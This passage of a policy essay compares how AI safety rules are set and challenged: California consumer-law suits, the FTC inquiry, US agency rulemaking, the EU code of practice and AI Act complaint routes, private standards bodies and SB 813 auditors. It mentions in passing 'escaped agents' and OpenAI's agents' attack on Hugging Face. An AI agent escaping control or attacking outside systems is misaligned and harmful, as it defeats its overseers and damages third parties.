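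A recent precedent helps outside groups. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), a doctors' group objected to an insurer's policy on referring patients to doctors outside its network, and its staff spent 200 to 250 hours responding. California's Supreme Court ruled that diverted staff time could count as lost money or property. To rely on this ruling, a group must have been pursuing a genuine mission that existed before the dispute, and it can't count time spent on the lawsuit or preparing for it.

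The nonprofits therefore have a reasonable chance of establishing standing, but their argument has weak points. The doctors' group was responding to one policy of one company, but the nonprofits have to connect their costs to five companies, whose models have caused different incidents. The Alliance for Secure AI also has to explain what it diverted resources from, since warning about AI is its normal work. The Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online, may find it easier to show that it diverted resources but harder to show that escaped agents threaten its mission.

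Federal courts are stricter about standing. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the US Supreme Court said that an organisation can't create standing simply by spending money to oppose what the defendant does, so the nonprofits have good reason to prefer a state court. If the companies moved the case to federal court and that court found no standing, it would normally have to send the case back.

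A watchdog with a narrower complaint might also sue under the UCL, arguing that a company's breach of SB 53 was "unlawful" and asking for an order to comply, even though only the attorney general can seek SB 53's own penalties. Nobody appears to have tested this argument. The Midas Project would also have to persuade a court that checking OpenAI's documents had taken staff away from other work, even though checking such documents is much of its work.

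Even with standing, the nonprofits might not get the order they want. California judges can decline to apply the UCL when a case would require them to set complex economic policy, and halting development at five companies might be such a case. OpenAI made a related argument in 2025, when a Hawaii resident sued to keep ChatGPT out of the state until it had adequate safeguards. According to the plaintiff's account in Today Headline, *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, the company said AI regulation was a "political question" for Congress and the president. A judge would probably be more comfortable ordering a company to correct a particular false statement than ordering it to halt development.

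### The FTC inquiry

On 30 September 2026 a senior FTC official confirmed an investigation into possible unfair or deceptive acts by AI companies (ABC News, *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). Two weeks later the commission sent Anthropic and OpenAI formal demands for information, which it confirmed to CBS (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Zweifel-Keegan cites an Axios report that each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. An investigator would need these records to compare what a company told consumers with what it knew.

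The FTC also planned to seek information from METR, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. A company's agreement with an evaluator can limit what the evaluator publishes, but it generally can't stop the evaluator from answering a valid government demand. The FTC might therefore see evidence that METR can't publish, though this may make companies more reluctant to give evaluators access.

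FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable for harm when they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that lead to hacks. Under that theory, developers could be liable for their conduct even if they had not broken a promise. The FTC had not said whether it had found any violations when Keith (2026) described its inquiry in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*.

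### Does liability make companies say less?

Nike's reaction to the *Kasky* ruling suggests that companies may say less when their public statements can be challenged in court. Nike withheld its next corporate responsibility report and limited its public statements on such issues. It published another report in 2005, naming more than 700 factories that made its products. By then it had settled with Kasky, and California's voters had made suits like his much harder to bring, so it is hard to know whether Nike would have resumed reporting under the old rules.

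Like SB 53, consumer law gives AI companies an incentive to be vague, because courts usually treat general boasts as "puffery" that no reasonable person would rely on. Florida may face this problem with the phrase "built with safety in mind".

The best reply is that a promise can do harm if nobody can enforce it. When a company says it will stop if things get dangerous, customers may trust its product more and legislators may see less need for a law. If fear of a lawsuit makes the company withdraw a promise it never meant to keep, people lose only a false reassurance.

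This argument is convincing for false claims about what a company is doing now, but less so for ambitious goals. A company that promises a difficult safeguard and delivers it late may still have done more than a rival that promised nothing. Deception law already makes roughly this distinction, since a sincere goal with a reasonable basis isn't deceptive just because the company misses it. Companies may still promise less than they safely could, because even a suit they expect to win is expensive and exposes their internal messages.

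The same law gives companies a reason to announce when they weaken a rule. If a company clearly tells people that it has dropped a safeguard, it is hard for anyone to claim they think the safeguard is still in place. But if the company leaves the old assurance on its website, it is making a false statement about its current practice.

The recent suits could also discourage warnings. The nonprofits and Florida both use executives' statements about danger against their companies, so a cautious lawyer might advise executives to say less about catastrophic risk as well as safeguards. But securities law requires companies that sell shares to the public to disclose material risks to investors. The nonprofits' complaint quotes one such disclosure, in which Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

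## How does norm-setting by companies differ from norm-setting under a statute?

Consumer law can punish a company for misleading people about a safety rule, but a company can openly drop a rule without a good reason. An American government agency usually needs a good reason to drop one, and people harmed by the change can challenge it in court. The EU invited nearly a thousand participants to help draft its code of practice, but very few people can formally complain when a developer breaks the rules behind the code.

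### How an American agency makes a rule

Congress often passes a statute and leaves the details to an agency. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out how most federal agencies make binding rules:

1. The agency publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. Courts also expect it to reveal the main data it relied on.
2. Anyone may send written comments, usually for 30 to 60 days, without showing that the rule affects them.
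3. The agency publishes the final rule with an explanation. It must answer significant comments, which are roughly those that would be a reason to change the rule if they were correct.
4. The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days later.
5. People harmed by the rule can challenge it in court. A judge can strike it down if the agency exceeded its authority, skipped a step or acted in a way that was "arbitrary" or "capricious".

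The duty to answer comments is especially useful to outsiders with few resources. If a watchdog with two staff points out a serious mistake in an agency's reasoning and the agency ignores the comment, a court may throw out the rule. A company can ignore the same kind of criticism of its safety framework.

People can also petition an agency to issue, change or repeal a rule, and the agency must briefly explain a refusal. In 1999 a group of environmental and other organisations asked the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit greenhouse gases from new cars. The EPA refused in 2003, but in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) the Supreme Court ruled that it had not given a reasoned explanation based on the statute. In 2009, ten years after the petition, the EPA formally found that the gases endangered the public.

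These duties have exceptions, including emergencies and foreign affairs, so a government can sometimes drop an AI rule almost as abruptly as a company can. Export law, for example, exempts export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting exports of advanced AI chips and model weights without first asking for comments. That May, two days before companies had to start complying, it announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. Legislatures don't have to give reasons when they repeal a statute either, though voters can later remove their members.

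### Why an agency needs a reason to withdraw a safety rule

The leading case on withdrawing a safety rule concerns a requirement to fit new cars with airbags or automatic seatbelts. The Department of Transportation issued the rule in 1977, to apply starting with the 1982 model year, and estimated that it would prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. In 1981, under a new president, the department's road safety agency withdrew the requirement before it took effect. The agency had learned that carmakers planned to use automatic belts in about 99% of cars. Drivers could easily detach most of these belts and leave them off, so the agency said it could no longer predict that the rule would save many lives.

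State Farm, an insurer that would have to pay for many of the injuries, challenged the decision. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the agency had acted arbitrarily. The agency could have required airbags if detachable belts were the problem, and it hadn't explained why it didn't consider doing so. Five of the nine justices also found that it had dismissed the benefits of automatic belts too quickly, since many people might leave a belt fastened out of inertia.

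The carmakers had argued that withdrawing a rule should receive the lighter scrutiny that courts give to a decision not to regulate. The Court disagreed and applied the same standard as for making a rule. The ruling entitled State Farm to a reasoned decision, but it did not restore the old rule or order anyone to install airbags. The Court sent the question back to the department, which issued a new rule in 1984 that phased in automatic restraints unless enough states passed seatbelt laws.

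The Court clarified the limits of this duty in *FCC v. Fox* (2009). An agency that changes its policy must show that it knows it is changing course and has good reasons, but it doesn't have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one. It must give a fuller explanation if it contradicts its earlier factual findings or if people have relied on the old policy.

Few revisions by companies would pass this test. When Google DeepMind removed a number from its threshold for AI research and said it had "sharpened" its definitions, it didn't acknowledge that it was weakening anything. Anthropic's revision of its promise to pause would do better, because the company admitted the change and explained it at length. A court applying *State Farm* might still ask whether Anthropic had considered a narrower change.

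### How the EU drafted its code

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes a more open process than any company has used for its own framework. The AI Office appointed independent experts to chair four working groups and write the text. Nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, campaigners, copyright holders and academics, joined the first meeting on 30 September 2024. They could comment at meetings or in writing within two weeks. The experts published drafts in November, December and March, and the final code came out on 10 July 2025, about two months late.

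Developers had more access than everyone else. The Commission invited them to separate workshops with the chairs because the code was mainly for them. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the campaign group LobbyControl, found that about 350 other organisations couldn't attend. Their members submitted questions through an online tool and voted on which ones the chairs should answer. They couldn't unmute themselves and could respond to speakers only with emojis. The secretary general of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of participants and didn't get one, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up to find allies. Campaigners got their own workshop only after the third draft, when they learned that only minor changes were still possible.

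That draft included several changes that developers wanted. It moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the risks that developers must assess to a list of risks for them to consider. Google and Microsoft had both asked for this in identical words. The draft also stopped requiring developers to check the copyright status of other people's datasets and instead required them to make "reasonable efforts" to get information about those datasets.

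The investigation comes from campaign groups and relies partly on anonymous insiders. It shows that developers got changes they had asked for, but not that their lobbying caused those changes. Google complained that other groups heavily outnumbered developers. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, quotes a Commission spokesperson who denied any "structural favouring" and said that all participants had used the same channels. That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own description of separate workshops for developers.

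Developers didn't get everything they wanted. Industry had argued that requiring outside evaluation of models went beyond the AI Act, but according to CSIS, the final code requires it unless a model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer can't find qualified evaluators. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

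Because the code was voluntary, developers had another kind of influence over it. The Commission offered signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, but it couldn't make developers sign, and Meta's chief lobbyist had threatened that the company wouldn't. One campaigner told the investigators that the code would be "a joke" if the developers refused. The drafters therefore had a reason to write something developers would accept. An agency writing a binding rule may also want the industry's cooperation, but the rule applies to companies whether or not they agree to it.

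Participants also had no right to a reasoned answer to their comments, because the AI Act doesn't require one. They could complain about the process to the European Ombudsman, who investigates how EU bodies behave but can't overturn their decisions. Euronews (2025) reported that the two campaign groups planned such a complaint about consultants who had helped the AI Office run the drafting. One consultancy, Wavestone, won a Microsoft partner award while working on the code. A public administration expert told the investigators that such ties don't automatically create a conflict of interest.

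### Who can complain under the AI Act

The AI Act has three formal routes for raising a problem. The widest is Article 85, which lets any person or organisation complain to the authority that supervises an AI product and requires the authority to take the complaint into account. But the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, through which the AI Office receives these complaints, excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55. Those articles set the duties of companies that develop general-purpose models, including the duty to assess and reduce serious risks. A member of the public might therefore be able to complain about ChatGPT as a product, but could not use the tool to complain that OpenAI had failed to assess the model behind it.

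Article 89 covers those duties but gives the right to complain only to "downstream providers", which build products on another company's model. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) asks them to identify themselves, give reasons and supply enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged breach. The Commission says it will examine what they send and tell them if a complaint is ineligible, but it doesn't promise a reasoned decision on eligible complaints.

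These businesses may hesitate to complain because they depend on the company they would be accusing. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the accused company can get access to the file, which the Commission keeps for ten years after closing the case. The published conditions don't mention a minimum size, so a watchdog that launched a small product built on the model might qualify, though the AI Office might well see this as a trick.

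Under Article 90, a scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows up to 60 experts on the panel and bars them from having a job or contract with a developer if it could affect their independence. A majority of members must support an alert. The AI Office must process it within two weeks and can then investigate or close it.

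A watchdog can't send an alert itself, but it can take its evidence to members of the panel, who may prepare one on their own initiative. If at least three members ask, the chair can also have hearings organised with outside groups, and the Commission must publish the conclusions. The panel could be a good route for evidence that a model is dangerous, but it is less suitable for a missing risk rating or a broken promise, which may not show that the model poses a concrete risk.

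Someone with none of these rights can still write to the AI Office or to a national authority. The AI Office can open an investigation on its own initiative, and a national authority can ask it to open one, according to the European Commission's *Recital 162*. Neither has to reply, so a watchdog with a complaint about a developer's risk assessment is in much the same position in the EU as in California.

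### Rules from standards bodies and private boards

Other industries get many of their rules from private organisations that no single company controls. Standards bodies, for example, write technical rules for products such as electrical wiring, and governments often adopt these rules as law. The American National Standards Institute accredits standards bodies that follow certain procedures. Under these procedures, no single interest group should normally hold more than a third of the seats on a committee that writes safety standards, and the public gets 30 to 60 days to comment. The committee must tell objectors in writing what it did about their objections and why, and they can appeal.

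Companies can still manipulate such a process. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association considered allowing plastic tubing for wires in its electrical code. Makers of steel tubing recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. Indian Head, a plastic tubing maker, appealed to the association's board, but the board let the vote stand. Indian Head then sued, and in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) the Supreme Court ruled that the steel makers were not immune from antitrust liability. Rules on balance and appeals are useful, but Indian Head also had to go to court.

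The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body, sets American accounting rules. Its seven full-time members must cut ties with their former employers. The board publishes drafts for comment, explains its conclusions and prints the reasons of members who disagree. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a public regulator, recognises the board's standards and can override them. Since 2002, public companies have funded the board through a compulsory fee, so it doesn't need donations from the firms whose accounts it governs.

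Even this board has given way to pressure. In 1993 it proposed that companies count employees' stock options as an expense, which would have lowered many companies' reported profits. Companies objected, the Senate voted 88 to 9 to urge the board to reconsider, and the board dropped the requirement. It adopted the rule in 2004, after a series of accounting scandals. But because the board had made its case in public, everyone could see what it had abandoned and who had pressed for the change. By contrast, the Frontier Model Forum's member developers fund it, and no regulator approves its work.

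*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes a larger role for private organisations. Governments would set the results they want, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, while the government would check their results and could revoke their licences. Hadfield and Clark expect private regulators to recruit technical staff and adapt their methods more easily than a government agency could.

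Developers may choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to catch this, which is reasonable where it can count accidents. Catching it is much harder when the risk is a catastrophe that has never happened, because careless and careful regulators may both have perfect records until something goes badly wrong.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat which suggests that who picks and pays the inspector matters a great deal. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories later polluted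 less.

### What California's SB 813 creates

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, along with a companion law on auditors, AB 1405. SB 813 creates an official status for auditors but says explicitly that no developer has to have an audit, so the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, the state's Government Operations Agency will designate qualified auditors as "independent verification organizations", or IVOs, and develop procedures for suspending them. Applicants propose the tests and methods they would use.

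The bill was originally closer to a regulatory market. An earlier version was titled "Multistakeholder regulatory organizations", according to Plural Policy's *SB 813*. A later version would have set up a state commission to publish minimum and advanced standards for assessing AI, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The final act has no such commission. It also lacks the two main parts of Hadfield and Clark's plan, since developers don't have to hire an IVO and the state doesn't set the results they must achieve.

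Developers may still want an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit met a standard identified under the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* suggests courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, though it calls the exact meaning unclear. The developer can choose the IVO and pay it market rates. The act forbids making payment depend on the result, but an auditor could still worry about losing the next contract. The Gujarat experiment gives some reason to take that worry seriously.

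The act gives outsiders a limited role. The agency must hold working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and it must report their findings to the legislature. It must consult civil society groups only "as appropriate". The act sets no comment period and doesn't require the agency to answer objections, although California's general law on rule-making may add these requirements.

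AB 1405 may prove more useful for checking promises. According to Mondaq, it requires reports on audits of compliance with state law to describe whether the company followed its internal safety standards. None of OpenAI's four embedded assessors is specifically examining that question. The audit is still voluntary, however, and Mondaq doesn't mention any duty to publish the report.

On 18 September, Newsom ordered the agency to publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027, eight months earlier than the act requires. He also asked for recommendations by 16 November on placing IVOs inside frontier AI companies and having them verify the companies' safety frameworks. Such an arrangement would be much closer to real supervision, but making it compulsory would probably need another law.

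### Removing a number in four settings

Suppose a safety rule forbids releasing a model if experts can get usable instructions for a biological weapon from it in more than 1 of 1,000 attempts. If someone wants to replace this limit with "an acceptable level of risk", what happens next depends on whether the rule was set by a company or under a statute.

If a company sets a numerical limit in its own safety framework, its leaders can approve a change to that limit in days. Outsiders may not learn of the change until it takes effect or, under California's SB 53, up to 30 days later. The company must publish a justification, but it might not mention the number there. Anyone can object publicly, but the company doesn't have to respond.

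At an accredited standards body, the committee would announce a proposed change to a standard and allow 30 to 60 days for comments. A biosecurity group could object even if it had no seat on the committee, and the committee would have to reply in writing. If the group had a direct interest in the standard, it could then appeal. The process might take a year or two.

An agency would have to publish its proposal, take comments and explain why it no longer wanted a number. It could say the test had become unreliable, but after *State Farm* it would also have to explain why it hadn't chosen a better test or a different number. Withdrawing the car safety rule in that case took about six months from proposal to decision, and the court case lasted nearly two more years. A challenger would also need standing. State Farm, as an insurer, could point to the claims it would have to pay, but standing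 could be difficult to show for a group worried about a future attack.

The procedure is least certain if the limit is in the **EU code**. The AI Act directs the AI Office to encourage reviews of the code but doesn't specify how to amend it. The office could repeat the process it used in 2024 and 2025, which took just over nine months, or consult fewer people, since the act doesn't require it to include civil society. Participants could object to a draft, but nobody would have to respond. It is also unclear whether anyone could challenge the change in court, because EU courts generally review only acts with legal effects and the code is voluntary.

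| | Company framework | Standards-body document | Agency rule | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may object? | Anyone, in public | Anyone may comment. People with a direct interest may appeal | Anyone may comment. People harmed by the change may sue | Groups and experts that the AI Office admits to the drafting |
| What can they see? | The new text and whatever explanation the company gives | The proposed change and the response to their objection | The proposal, the main evidence, most comments and the agency's reasons | Drafts, but not necessarily what developers say in their own workshops |
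| Who decides? | The company's leaders and board | A committee with limits on each interest group | The agency, subject to review by a court | Experts appointed by the AI Office write the text. The Commission and member states assess it |
| Who owes a reasoned answer? | Nobody owes one to a critic, though SB 53 requires a general justification | The committee | The agency, if the comment is significant | Nobody |
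| What remedy follows? | Usually bad publicity | The appeal may send the change back to the committee | A court can cancel the change or send it back | The Ombudsman can criticise the process |
| How long does it take? | Days or weeks | Perhaps one or two years | Often more than a year, plus any court case | About nine months for the first code |

### Is the slower process worth it?

Companies have a strong argument that they can set norms faster than agencies can. The Government Accountability Office (2012), which audits the federal government, found that 58 workplace safety and health standards took more than seven years on average to issue. Seven years ago, the best-known language model was GPT-2, which could barely keep a story consistent for a page. A test that an agency proposed then would be useless now. OpenAI, by contrast, announced its 30-minute rule for safety alarms about a month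 after it discovered its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

Companies know more about their models than anyone else, and they can try an idea before anyone is sure it works. Safety frameworks began as this kind of experiment. If Congress had passed detailed rules in 2023, it might have written the wrong tests into law and left companies with little reason to look for better ones.

A company's rule applies only to that company, which is why Anthropic and OpenAI both worry about less careful competitors. A statute or agency rule can bind all developers. Such a rule also gives a say to people who would suffer from a disaster but will never work for a developer or buy its products.

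Companies can regain some of that say through public rule-making. One risk is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. In *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters studied 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution. Industry sent about 81% of the comments and public interest groups about 4%. Industry also had far more contact with the agency than public interest groups did before the agency published its proposals. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined 40 rules from four agencies and found that the agencies tended to change their rules in the direction business wanted.

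Some of this influence is legitimate, because companies know what a rule will cost and which parts won't work. AI regulators may depend on companies even more than other regulators do. CSIS notes that largely the same companies and experts have advised lawmakers in California and Brussels, so moving a decision from a company to a government may bring in fewer new people than expected.

But the risk of agency capture is a weak reason to leave the rules with companies, because companies have more control over frameworks they write entirely themselves than over an agency's rules, even if they send the agency most of its comments. A captured agency also still has to answer the 4%, and it leaves a record that a court can examine.

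Governments can also trade some public control for speed. Under an earlier version of SB 53, California's attorney general would have reported to the legislature if smaller developers became dangerous, but covering those developers would have required a new law. The EU's AI Office can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk on its own authority. CSIS calls the Californian approach much slower, "albeit more democratic".

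Companies could adopt the most useful parts of agency procedure without waiting for an agency. They could tighten a rule immediately but publish any plan to weaken one 30 days in advance, with the old and new wording, and answer the significant objections. This would do little to slow them in an emergency, when they would normally want stricter rules. It would sometimes keep an outdated test in force for an extra month, but that seems a minor drawback. The company would still have the final say, and a critic who got a poor answer could not challenge it in court.
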